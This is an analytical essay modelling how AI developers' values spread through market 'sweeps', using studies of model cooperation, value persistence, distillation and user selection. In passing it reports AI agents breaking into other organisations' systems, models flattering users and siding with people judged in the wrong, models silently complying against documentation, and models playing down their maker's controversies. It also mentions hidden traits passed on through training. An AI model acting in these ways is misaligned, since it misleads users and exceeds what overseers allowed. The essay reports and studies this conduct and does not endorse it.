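In over 220,000 cases, at least two models disagreed significantly. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and disagreement within any one pair was enough for a case to count. Most of the models diverged in more than 70,000 cases, or just under a quarter of all cases. In the cases with the most disagreement, Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often than the others did, OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and technical excellence, and Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth. For some values, such as business effectiveness, the models differed widely, but the differences did not follow developer lines.

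These figures overstate how often models differ in ordinary use, because the researchers wanted requests that would force a conflict. Claude models also wrote roughly two-thirds of the requests and did the rating, so the results may favour distinctions that Claude models tend to draw.

Differences also appear when models have to act. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games from economics. Ten of the games were cooperation games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if both cooperate. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the prisoner's dilemma once. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its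 size, generation or reasoning ability did.

Suppose people used three models equally: Claude Opus 4.6 (which cooperates 71.5% of the time), GPT-5.4 (48.4%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (35.7%). V would be about 220, and a sweep with y = 0.6 would typically change the average cooperation rate by about nine percentage points.

It also matters which of a developer's models people use. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, and its four larger models about 70%. Switching from a large Claude model to a small one would change the cooperation rate more than switching from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.4.

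Newer models differ in programming work too. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave AI agents small programming tasks in which the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash always went along without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did. Each agent had only six chances, so smaller differences would mean little, but a difference between zero out of six and six out of six is hard to attribute to chance.

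Political attitudes vary as well. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. Each model then rated how favourable its description was, without being told that the description was its own. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably. Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders got more favourable descriptions from Chinese models answering in Chinese. Some of this gap comes from the language, because the same model gave different assessments in different languages. But the study also found differences in progressive values among American models.

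A developer's position on one trait may help predict its position on others. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) tested 18 models from six developers on 18 traits. Fourteen of these were faults, such as overconfidence and several kinds of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five developers had results for all fourteen faults, and their ranking was fairly consistent from fault to fault. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, was 0.53. Anthropic came first or second on 13 faults, and Meta came last on ten.

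The fourteen rankings are not fully independent, because five concern sycophancy and two measure the same fault with the scale reversed. One small model accounts for much of Meta's poor result. Models from the same developer differed about as much as the developers' averages did, so a developer's name only roughly predicts how any one of its models behaves.

### Signs of convergence

Other research suggests that values are becoming more alike. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose repeatedly between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favours it, with some random variation around an average μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

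Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If both standard deviations are 1 and x's average utility is 1 higher, the model chooses x about 76% of the time.

More capable models had more similar utilities, even across developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train on much of the same text.

Part of the trend could come from noise. The weaker models in the study gave less consistent answers, and random errors make any two sets of answers look less alike. If two models' true utilities have a correlation of 0.9, the measured correlation will be 0.45 when noise is half the variance in each set of measurements, and about 0.86 when it is 5%. Similarity could therefore appear to grow with capability even if the underlying values were equally similar at every level of capability. The most capable models would still have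 much in common.

Two papers found similar clustering with other methods. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the choices of ten leading models in 3,000 everyday dilemmas, and every pair of models had a correlation of at least 0.99. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey. The advanced models formed a tight cluster at the edge of the human range.

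Despite these results, models could still behave very differently. The correlations in *Knowing But Not Doing* are calculated from totals for ten broad values, such as security and achievement, so two models could choose each value equally often overall and still disagree about many individual dilemmas. The models' descriptions of their own values also predicted their choices poorly, with an average correlation of 0.32. Affonso found that 25 models were nearly alike at coordinating with a partner but differed more at cooperating when cooperating required a sacrifice.

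*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) shows that the setting in which a model is deployed changes how it ranks countries, which complicates any claim that a model has fixed values. Two models that look alike when tested outside any product could therefore behave differently inside two companies' products.

Draft could thus affect how models handle conflicts between values while having little effect on which broad values they favour. If models' conduct also converged, it would hardly matter which developer made the next breakthrough. That would be reassuring only if the shared values were good. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If every developer's models had this bias, it would be in use whichever developer won, and chance would not be the cause. Users who objected would have no alternative until some developer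 changed its model.

### How values enter a model

Whether values stay linked to a developer depends partly on how they got into its models. They first come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The model gets most of its knowledge this way, and its first attitudes too, because the text is full of opinions and examples of conduct.

Developers then train the model to behave as an assistant. Some write down the conduct they want in a document called a specification or constitution. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. A model then judges which of two answers follows the principles better, and further training rewards answers like the better one. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the model learns to reason through written safety rules before it answers. Developers also reward answers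 that human raters prefer, and some train for a particular character.

A written specification leaves many cases unclear. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using three AI models as judges. All five broke the specification in 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed little with one another, and in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most. Some of these cases involved conflicting rules, such as assuming that users mean well and withholding risky information. The judges agreed with one another only about 70% of the time. So even if a developer keeps the same specification for years, its next model may handle the unclear cases differently.

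The later stages of training are easier to change than pretraining without losing capability. Pretraining supplies the knowledge that makes a model useful, and changing the attitudes it produces would mean altering the data and repeating the most expensive part of training. Retraining a finished model costs far less. Mazeika and colleagues retrained one to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell, including in situations outside the training. For each value, Zhang, Chen and colleagues first tried instructions or step-by-step reasoning, which take less computation than retraining, and retrained the model only where these didn't work. They report that this moved the values towards the target without reducing general ability.

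The forum experiments described earlier also changed small models' values within a few rounds of training. Such changes can be accidental. Affonso cites work by Betley and colleagues in which training on a narrow task made models misbehave in unrelated areas.

This is a problem for the draft argument, which depends on values that both differ between developers and last. If Mazeika and colleagues are right about pretraining, the values it produces should last, but developers largely share them. Affonso attributes the differences in cooperation to the later stages of training, which developers can redo with every release. So the values that differ most may also be the easiest for developers to change. But Affonso's evidence is observational, and developers may not want to change their models' values even if they can do so easily.

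Customers can also loosen the linkage through their choice of software to run a model in. In Parikh's programming tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently went along with the user in three of six replies when it ran in Google's own tool, and in all six when it ran in OpenCode, which works with many models. Some of what users experience as the model's values therefore comes from the software around it.

### Copying a model through its answers

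A rival can copy a breakthrough by distillation, which means training its own model on the better model's answers. If those answers include flattery or ready refusals, the rival's model will learn those habits along with the skill, unless engineers remove the examples that show them. Without filtering, distillation would carry the innovator's values to its competitors' customers, so a sweep could spread those values beyond the innovator's own share of use.

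Filtering may miss some traits. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning (summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026). For example, they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers alone. The student sometimes became obsessed with cats too, although the training data never mentioned them. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and Cloud and colleagues also found it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

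Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when teacher and student had different base models (the networks before final training). Most rival developers build their own base models, so they should be able to copy a skill without picking up hidden traits, which is the equivalent of recombination in genetics. A developer that distils new models from older ones with the same base could pass traits on unintentionally, which would make its values more persistent.

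*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general the effect is. LoRA is a low-compute form of retraining that leaves the original network unchanged and adjusts a small set of added numbers. If the effect depends on LoRA, as the title claims, hidden traits should matter less when developers retrain the whole network.

### Value persistence

Value persistence, written h, is the fraction of a developer's distinctive value profile that survives into its next model. "Distinctive" means different from other developers' profiles at the time. If every developer's models become more honest by the same amount, the differences between developers remain, so h is 1.

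Persistence determines how much of a sweep's effect lasts. Let m be the average score of all AI use on some trait, and v the score of the winner's model. The sweep gives the winner's model a fraction y of the mix, so the average moves by

(1 − y)m + yv − m = y(v − m).

Now the winner releases its next model, which keeps a fraction h of the difference v − m. The part of the shift that lasts is hy(v − m). The randomizing effect of a sweep depends on the square of the shift, so it falls from y² to

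(hy)².

With y = 0.6 and h = 0.5, it falls from 0.36 to 0.09. Halving persistence removes three-quarters of the lasting effect.

| Value persistence h | Lasting effect (hy)² when y = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.014 |

This simplified calculation covers only the use that the sweep moved, holds the rivals' values constant, assumes that the average replaces whatever the winner's next model loses, and allows for only one release. If k releases follow before the next sweep and each keeps a fraction h of the difference, the lasting effect is (hᵏy)². Three releases with h = 0.8 keep about half of the original difference, so frequent releases can wear down even fairly persistent values.

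### How to measure it

A researcher could give the same tests to old and new models from several developers. For each trait, let d be a developer's score minus the average of its rivals' scores at the time. Then

h = Σ(d_old × d_new) / Σ(d_old²),

where the sums run over traits and developers. Scores on different traits would first need a common scale. If every difference shrinks by half, h is 0.5, and if the differences all reverse, h is negative.

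The tests should cover traits that a model shows consistently across tasks. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) began with 318 possible behavioural features of agents. Only 179 were reproducible when the same model repeated the same task. Of these, 118 also held across different kinds of task, and 79 of those distinguished one model from another. Many of the 79 concern the agent's use of language, so a study of values could use only some of them.

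It helps to test all the models at the same time, because a company can change how a model behaves without releasing a new one. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a hosted model's moral judgments in June and August while requesting the same fixed version. By August, one component of its bias had halved, another was unchanged, and the model had started to refuse two veterinary questions. Random error in the old scores also makes h look too low, so researchers should repeat each test and correct for the error.

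These checks needn't be expensive, as most of Parikh's tests cost a median of three cents per model. But Parikh warns that public test questions can end up in training data, so each round needs some new ones.

### What the data show so far

No one seems to have published an estimate of h, but Affonso's figures are enough to calculate it roughly for one trait. The table uses two recent large models from each of three developers. All six played against the same kinds of fixed strategy.

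| Developer | Older model's cooperation rate | Newer model's cooperation rate | Older model minus rivals | Newer model minus rivals | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 70.4% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | +30.8 | +29.5 | 0.96 |
| OpenAI | 23.0% (GPT-5.3) | 48.4% (GPT-5.4) | −40.3 | −5.2 | 0.13 |
| Google | 56.2% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 35.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | +9.5 | −24.3 | −2.6 |

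Anthropic's cooperation rate hardly changed, OpenAI's moved most of the way to its rivals' average, and Google's went from above the average to below it. Google's value of −2.6 looks extreme mainly because its older model was close to its rivals, and dividing by a small difference exaggerates any change. Applying the formula above to the three developers together gives h ≈ 0.33. With y = 0.6, the lasting effect would be about 0.04. In the earlier example, about three of the nine points by which a sweep moved average cooperation would remain after the next release.

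This calculation covers one trait and three developers, with 56 to 90 cooperation games per model. It illustrates the method and gives only a weak estimate of h.

The smaller models changed even more over a longer period. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's "Mini" models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini), while that of Google's "Flash" models rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) and then 56.8% (Gemini 3). OpenAI started 42 points ahead of Google and ended about 50 points behind. A company that chose OpenAI's small model because it cooperated would have lost that cooperation within two generations.

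Other traits seem more persistent. In another of Parikh's tests, users put 38 models under social pressure, for instance by begging for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. But how models resisted depended on their developer, not their release date. Anthropic's models named the user's feelings, warned of consequences and offered an alternative. Google's cited their own nature or rules three times as often as the average model. These habits may be closer to style than to values, and a developer could keep its style while changing its priorities.

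Bosnjakovic found that sycophancy and other faults also declined across the industry, while much of the difference between developers remained. Across four major upgrades, each by a different developer, the newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons. Anthropic's oldest model in the study still deferred less to authority than the newest models from most other developers.

For this reason, studies of change in a single line of models cannot estimate h. *The Moving Target* (2026) followed four families of open models and found that scores on tests of trustworthiness moved by an average of eight percentage points between releases, 3.6 times the change expected by chance. This could mean that a family lost its distinctive profile, or that all the families moved together.

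On this evidence, persistence varies by trait and by developer. The effect of a sweep towards one developer on AI conduct could last for years if that developer's values are stable, but might mostly fade after a release or two if it revises its models heavily.

Low persistence does not make the values in use more stable, however. Unlike a mutation, which starts on a single chromosome, a new release can replace the model for all of a developer's users within weeks. If a developer with 70% of AI use replaced a model that cooperates 50% of the time with one that cooperates 6% of the time, the average cooperation rate across all AI use would fall by about 31 percentage points, without any user changing developer. The sweep would then matter mainly because it determined which developer controls the next release, and less because of the values it spread.

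## Compare users' selection on values with the rate of sweeps

The fourth premise of the draft argument is that users select only weakly on values. Testing it means comparing how fast users' preferences about values change which AIs people use with how fast breakthroughs change this for reasons other than values.

The first of these speeds is direct selection, s, the yearly change in the log odds of a share x, ln(x/(1 − x)), that the values themselves cause. A constant preference changes the log odds at a constant rate, but it adds many percentage points to a share near 50% and very few to a share near zero.

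### When selection outweighs draft

A rough criterion follows from Gillespie's formula. Draft removes a fraction ρE(y²) of the diversity per year, so chance needs about 1/(ρE(y²)) years to settle a contest between two sets of values. In that time, selection changes the log odds by s/(ρE(y²)). If this number is far below 1, chance settles the contest before users' preferences have made much difference. Selection therefore outweighs draft roughly when

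s > ρE(y²).

The simplest case has complete sweeps, so y = 1 and the criterion becomes s > ρ. Suppose also that each sweep starts in proportion to share, as in Gillespie's model. The values that win the next sweep then take over for good, and their chance of winning it is their expected share when it arrives. Starting from x, the share after t years of selection is

x(t) = xeˢᵗ / (1 − x + xeˢᵗ).

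If sweeps arrive at random at rate ρ, the chance of winning the next one is

P = ∫ ρe^(−ρt) x(t) dt,

taken over all waiting times t from zero upwards. The answer depends only on x and on s/ρ, which is the change in log odds during an average wait. When s = ρ, the integral reduces to x ln(1/x)/(1 − x), or 0.40 for a starting share of 0.2.

At the other extreme, sweeps are small and frequent, and draft behaves like drift. The standard formula for drift with selection gives a set of values' chance of eventually taking over as (1 − e^(−2ax))/(1 − e^(−2a)), where a is s/(ρE(y²)). The table compares the two cases for values that start with 20% of use.

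| s/(ρE(y²)) | Chance of taking over, complete sweeps | Chance of taking over, many small sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

At a ratio of 0.1, users' preferences hardly matter. At a ratio of 1, they roughly double the preferred values' chance of winning, but those values still lose about 60% of the time. Even at a ratio of 10, the preferred values lose to a complete sweep 14% of the time, because the sweep sometimes comes before they have had time to spread.

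The threshold is about 0.01 under the low estimate for consumers (half a sweep a year with y = 0.15) and 0.25 under the high estimate for businesses (one sweep a year with y = 0.5). For a developer with 20% of use, the low threshold is equivalent to gaining less than 0.2 percentage points a year, and the high threshold to gaining more than four.

### When breakthroughs do not follow share

Under Gillespie's rule, a larger share also raises a value's chance of winning the next sweep. If that chance is fixed instead, the value soon loses most of the share it gains from being popular.

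Suppose a developer grows from 20% to 24% of all AI use because people like its values. A rival then makes a breakthrough and takes three-fifths of every other developer's use, so the first developer falls to 9.6%. If nobody had cared about its values, it would have fallen from 20% to 8%. The sweep has therefore shrunk its gain from four points to 1.6. Another such sweep would shrink the gain to about 0.6 points, and a complete sweep would eliminate it.

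The threshold for s is also higher in this case. On average, sweeps pull a developer's share x towards its chance of innovating, p, at a rate of ρy(p − x), so the strength of users' preferences, s, has to be compared with ρy, which is larger than ρy². If a developer had a one-in-four chance of each breakthrough and an s of 0.23, its average share could never exceed about 36% on the high estimate of ρ and y, however long users preferred its values.

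A developer that never makes a breakthrough is in a worse position. Each sweep by a rival multiplies the developer's share by 1 − y, so a small share shrinks unless s is greater than ρ ln(1/(1 − y)). The geneticist Nick Barton found a similar critical value in 1994. Neher explains that a mutation favoured too weakly to reach that value has little chance of spreading before the next strong sweep reduces its frequency.

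| Where breakthroughs arise | s must exceed about | Low estimate (consumers) | High estimate (businesses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to share | ρy² | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| At fixed odds | ρy | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Always at a rival | ρ ln(1/(1 − y)) | 0.08 | 0.69 |

Since sales pay for part of the industry's research, most developers should fall somewhere between the first two rows.

Values can also spread without any users switching developers. Neher and Shraiman found that when many sweeps overlap, any one of them affects an older variant less, because recombination has spread that variant over many genetic backgrounds. A popular value could gain the same protection if several developers adopted it to please their users, because it would then survive a sweep by any of those developers. A study that counted only people who switched developers would miss this kind of selection.

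### How to estimate selection on values

If a developer's values raise its share from 20% to 24% in a year, then

s = ln(0.24/0.76) − ln(0.20/0.80) ≈ 0.23.

In Ramp's data, Anthropic's share of its and OpenAI's combined business customers rose from 29% to 52% in a year, a change of 0.98 in log odds. It is hard to tell how much of this rise was due to values. They would have to explain about a quarter of it for s to reach the business threshold of 0.25, and the growth could equally be due to Anthropic's coding tools.

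Geneticists face the same problem when a variant spreads because of other variants linked to it. *Allele frequency divergence reveals ubiquitous influence of positive selection in Drosophila* found total selection of about 1% on individual DNA sites in fruit flies, and concluded that most of it must come from linked sites. It warns that researchers who attribute all the selection measured at a site to that site alone can greatly overestimate direct selection. More sensitive measurements probably won't solve this, because they would measure the same total more precisely.

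For influenza, *Components of Selection in the Evolution of the Influenza Virus* estimates an "inherent" and an "effective" selection coefficient for each variant. The inherent coefficient measures the variant's own advantage, and the effective one adds the influence of the variants inherited with it. The method distinguishes the two using data on which variants occur together. A variant that succeeds alongside beneficial variants and fails alongside harmful ones probably has little effect of its own.

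An equivalent study of AI would compare developers whose models have similar skills and prices but different values. Suppose one developer's share rises from 20% to 24% in a year and another's rises from 20% to 23%. Values could then explain a difference of only ln(24/23), or about 0.04, instead of 0.23.

Surveys of what buyers look for aren't enough to estimate s, because a manager may sincerely rank safety first and still choose on price when every model on the shortlist seems safe enough. It would be more useful to offer buyers pairs of models that differ in conduct and price, and see how much capability or money they would give up for the conduct they prefer. Firms' spending suggests that values matter much less to them than other considerations. The two large shifts in business spending since 2025 followed Anthropic's success in coding and then OpenAI's cheaper models.

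### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older GPT-4o. Many of them protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and promised to give the new model a warmer tone (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*).

The episode is good evidence that some people care about a model's character, since they were asking for the older, less capable one. Lai (2026), in *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts on X over nine days. About 27% expressed emotional attachment, for example by giving GPT-4o a name or calling it a friend, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. But the collective protest arose mainly because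 OpenAI had forced the change on people, not just because of attachment.

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, found similar attachment in 150 Japanese and English posts, whose writers often described GPT-4o as a trusted partner or an AI boyfriend. Neither study can show how common such feelings were, because people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post. Attachment also isn't a judgment of merit, since people can become fond of a model that gives them bad advice.

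There were probably few devoted users. AI Newspaper Today's *The #Keep4o Movement* puts them at about 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 800,000 people, but the site is little known and the figure is uncertain. If ChatGPT had 79% of the market and all of these people had left for rivals, its share would have dropped to 78.9%. That is an s of about 0.005, below even the lowest threshold. The effect on revenue could have been larger if many of them were subscribers.

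These numbers greatly understate their influence on OpenAI, because the company changed its product before most of them had left. That influence was also temporary, since The Decoder reported that OpenAI later set a final shutdown date of 13 February 2026.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The clearest case of users choosing an AI based on its values came at the end of February 2026, after Anthropic refused to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude and lost its Pentagon contract. OpenAI replaced it with a deal worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). That same weekend, Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, and *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (Axios, 2026) noted calls on social media to abandon ChatGPT.

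No new model release explains the timing, which makes the episode unusually useful for estimating s. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives daily figures from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. On Saturday 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as the day before. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday. Its daily US users grew by 12%, 5% and 8% on three successive days, or about 27% in all.

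ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but were then only 2% below the previous week's level. Uninstalls had made headlines because they are normally rare, and for the same reason even a fourfold increase involved few of ChatGPT's users.

Suppose ChatGPT permanently lost 2% of its users, starting from 79% of the market. The log odds of its share would fall by 0.09 if those users all joined rivals, but by only 0.02 if they all gave up AI assistants. One such loss a year would therefore give an s between 0.02 and 0.09. That is above the consumer threshold if a developer's chance of a breakthrough rises with its market share, but at best close to the threshold if that chance is fixed.

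The lower part of the range looks more likely. Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. If the ratio was similar in the United States, ChatGPT lost 1.2 users for each existing Claude user, while Claude gained 0.27. Even if all of Claude's new users came from ChatGPT, they would be less than a quarter of the people who left. Some of the others may have chosen Gemini, whose downloads also rose faster than usual that weekend.

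Even these figures may overstate the effect of values. Claude was already rising in the App Store after its Super Bowl advertisements, which had moved it from 42nd place into the top ten (OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). Lee also mentions a new feature that let people import their saved memories from other assistants into Claude.

ChatGPT had also been losing market share for other reasons. In the year before the dispute, Gemini's share of the app market rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok's from 1.6% to 15.2%, according to Apptopia data in Fortune (2026). Gemini's rise alone is a change of 0.67 in log odds, more than seven times the highest estimate for the boycott. A researcher comparing market shares before and after 2026 would have to subtract that trend first.

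Publicity about the dispute may also have brought new people to AI assistants. Daniel McCarthy, a co-author of Cohen and colleagues' study of model launches, said in a University of Maryland Smith School article (2026) that millions of users had moved towards Claude. He added that, despite appearances, this gain did not come at the other company's expense, because the dispute had drawn so much attention to AI assistants in general.

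The loss of users would also have to last to count as selection. One boycott is also weak evidence of a yearly rate, because people who feel strongly about military contracts can leave ChatGPT over them only once.

The Pentagon also chose on values. It rejected a supplier because of the limits the supplier placed on its model, while the boycotters chose the same supplier because of those limits. When buyers want opposite things, their choices partly cancel out, so the net s can be small even if many buyers care a great deal.

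A boycott can even cause hitchhiking. Someone who left ChatGPT for Claude over a military contract also got Claude's habits of honesty, caution and style, and may not have compared them with ChatGPT's. Such users selected directly for one policy on military use, and Claude's other values spread with it.

### The agent incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. If safety failures drove customers away, use of these companies' AI should then have fallen at least slightly.

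No selection on values is visible in the business figures. The share of firms in Ramp's data that paid OpenAI was the same in October as a year earlier, and Anthropic's run rate kept rising after July.

These totals don't rule out a small effect, since both companies might have grown faster without the incidents. Customers also had little reason to switch between them, since both had had similar failures. Buyers who care about safety can select for it only if they can find a safer supplier that does the job about as well.

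Users also need to know how developers and their models behave, and they may ask the models themselves. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether the answers are even-handed by asking 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories, some of which concerned the model's own maker. It found that some models played down their maker's controversies. In one of the most extreme answers, GPT-5.5 advised a user against boycotting OpenAI or using it much less. If many people rely on such answers, a developer will lose fewer users over its misconduct than it otherwise would.

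### When users prefer flattery

Users can also select strongly on values and make the outcome worse. Sycophancy is the best-studied example. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined how common it is, how it affects people and whether they like it.

The researchers began by giving 11 models several thousand requests for advice. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did. Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

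Two experiments then tested the effect on users. In one, 804 people imagined being the writer in one of four such disputes and read an AI answer that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the AI to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how people's average ratings differed between the flattering and the critical AI.

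| Rating | After reading an answer | After a live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's response | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

The flattering AI made people less willing to apologise or put things right, and they liked and trusted it more. They called it objective or fair as often as other people said the same of the critical AI, so some of them may have wanted an impartial opinion and believed they were getting one.

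The live experiment is only partial evidence that people like flattery. Its critical AI had instructions to find fault with participants, who may have disliked being criticized. A neutral or tactful model might have scored as well as the flattering one. Participants also reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they came back.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared ordinary chatbots, based on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, with more sycophantic versions, which is closer to the choice developers face. Participants didn't know which kind they had. They rated the conversation and said whether they would like the same chatbot for a future task, and the researchers acted on some participants' answers. If anything, people liked the more sycophantic versions slightly less.

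The two results are compatible if people like some flattery but not too much. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that companies may already have adjusted their models to the level users prefer. Cheng and colleagues mention that one update to GPT-4o provoked a public backlash for being too sycophantic, so demand for flattery has a limit. But the level users prefer may be higher than what is good for them. In the Reddit cases, ordinary models sided about half the time with people the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

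If so, users' preferences would stop flattery from growing without limit, but a developer that reduced it to a healthier level would lose users. Suppose a more honest model starts with 20% of use and loses users to flattering rivals at a rate equal to the rate of complete sweeps, so that s/ρ = −1. Its chance of winning the next sweep is about 11%, compared with 20% if users were indifferent. Flattering values that started with 20% of use and gained users at the same rate would have a 40% chance. Chance still affects which values win, but the outcome is biased towards the worse ones.

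The size of this effect is uncertain. On a generous reading of Cheng and colleagues' results, a flattering developer might keep 13% more of its users each year than a critical one. That would be an advantage of about 0.12 in log odds, above all three consumer thresholds but below all three business ones. Selection for flattery is therefore more likely to outweigh draft in personal use, where sweeps have been small, than in business use.

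Users' selection can also work without competition between developers. Companies train models partly on users' ratings, and if people rate flattering answers higher, each round of training can make a model more sycophantic even if no customer leaves. Every developer that trains this way faces the same pressure, so a sweep by any one of them might hardly change the average level of flattery.

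## Test whether better values and breakthroughs go together

The fifth premise of the draft argument is that merit does not affect who makes the next breakthrough. If it does, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Give each developer i a merit score mᵢ and a chance pᵢ of making the next breakthrough. If the innovator then takes all AI use, the expected merit of the values in use is

E(m) = Σ pᵢmᵢ.

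Suppose four developers have merit scores of 80, 60, 50 and 30 out of 100.

| Chances of innovating, from best developer to worst | Expected merit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 each | 55 | 18 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 63 | 16 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 47 | 16 |

With equal chances, the expected merit is the average of the four scores. In the second row, the link between merit and innovation is strong: the best developer is four times as likely to innovate as the worst, which raises the expected merit by eight points. But the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical outcome lies from the expected one, is twice as large as that gain. The best developer still loses 60% of the time, and the winner's merit is below 55 in 30% of cases.

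Luck partly averages out over many sweeps. The average merit over ten complete sweeps has a standard deviation of about 5 points, less than the 8 points the link adds. But the average is not very reassuring if bad values could do lasting harm while they dominate. If the worst developer has a 10% chance of winning each sweep, it has a 65% chance of winning at least one of ten. If all developers have equal chances, that figure is 94%.

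Smaller sweeps also reduce the role of luck. If the chances stay fixed and each sweep replaces a fraction y of the mix, the average merit of all AI use eventually fluctuates around the same expected value as with complete sweeps (63 in the second row), but its variance is y/(2 − y) times as large. The standard deviation therefore falls from 16 to about 9 when y = 0.5, and to below 5 when y = 0.15.

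A positive link doesn't guarantee that values improve from where they are now. If developer i has a share xᵢ of use, a sweep has an expected effect on average merit of

yΣ(pᵢ − xᵢ)mᵢ.

Suppose the best of the four developers already has 70% of use and the others have 10% each, so average merit is 70. Even with the favourable chances in the second row, a complete sweep would lower it to 63 on average, because the best developer's chance of innovating is smaller than its share of use.

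### Reasons for a link in either direction

Good conduct makes an AI agent more useful. If an agent exceeds its instructions or misreports its work, somebody has to check what it did and perhaps undo it. A developer that is good at alignment (getting models to behave as intended) might therefore be the first to automate a new kind of job.

Alignment research can also make models more capable. For example, safety researchers helped develop training on human ratings, which made chatbots far more useful. But once such a method is public, rivals can use it whatever their values, so its inventor's advantage may be brief.

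Careful developers may find it easier to recruit talented researchers who worry about AI. Testing this would require comparing developers' safety records with the researchers they gain and lose, after allowing for differences in pay and computing power.

On the other hand, safety work takes time and money. Staff and computers used to test a model for dangerous behaviour can't be used at the same time to make the next one more capable, and a model that fails its tests needs more training. A developer that skips these steps can release sooner.

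Developers seem to take this drawback seriously. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine developers by a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some had made a pause conditional on what their competitors do.

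### Safety grades and capability

If good values help developers innovate, or if something else causes both good values and innovation, the most capable developers should tend to have better safety records. For the July 2026 edition of the index, a panel of seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The overall score runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table also shows grades for "current harms", the area most concerned with how models behave.

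| Developer | Overall score | Current harms | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | yes |
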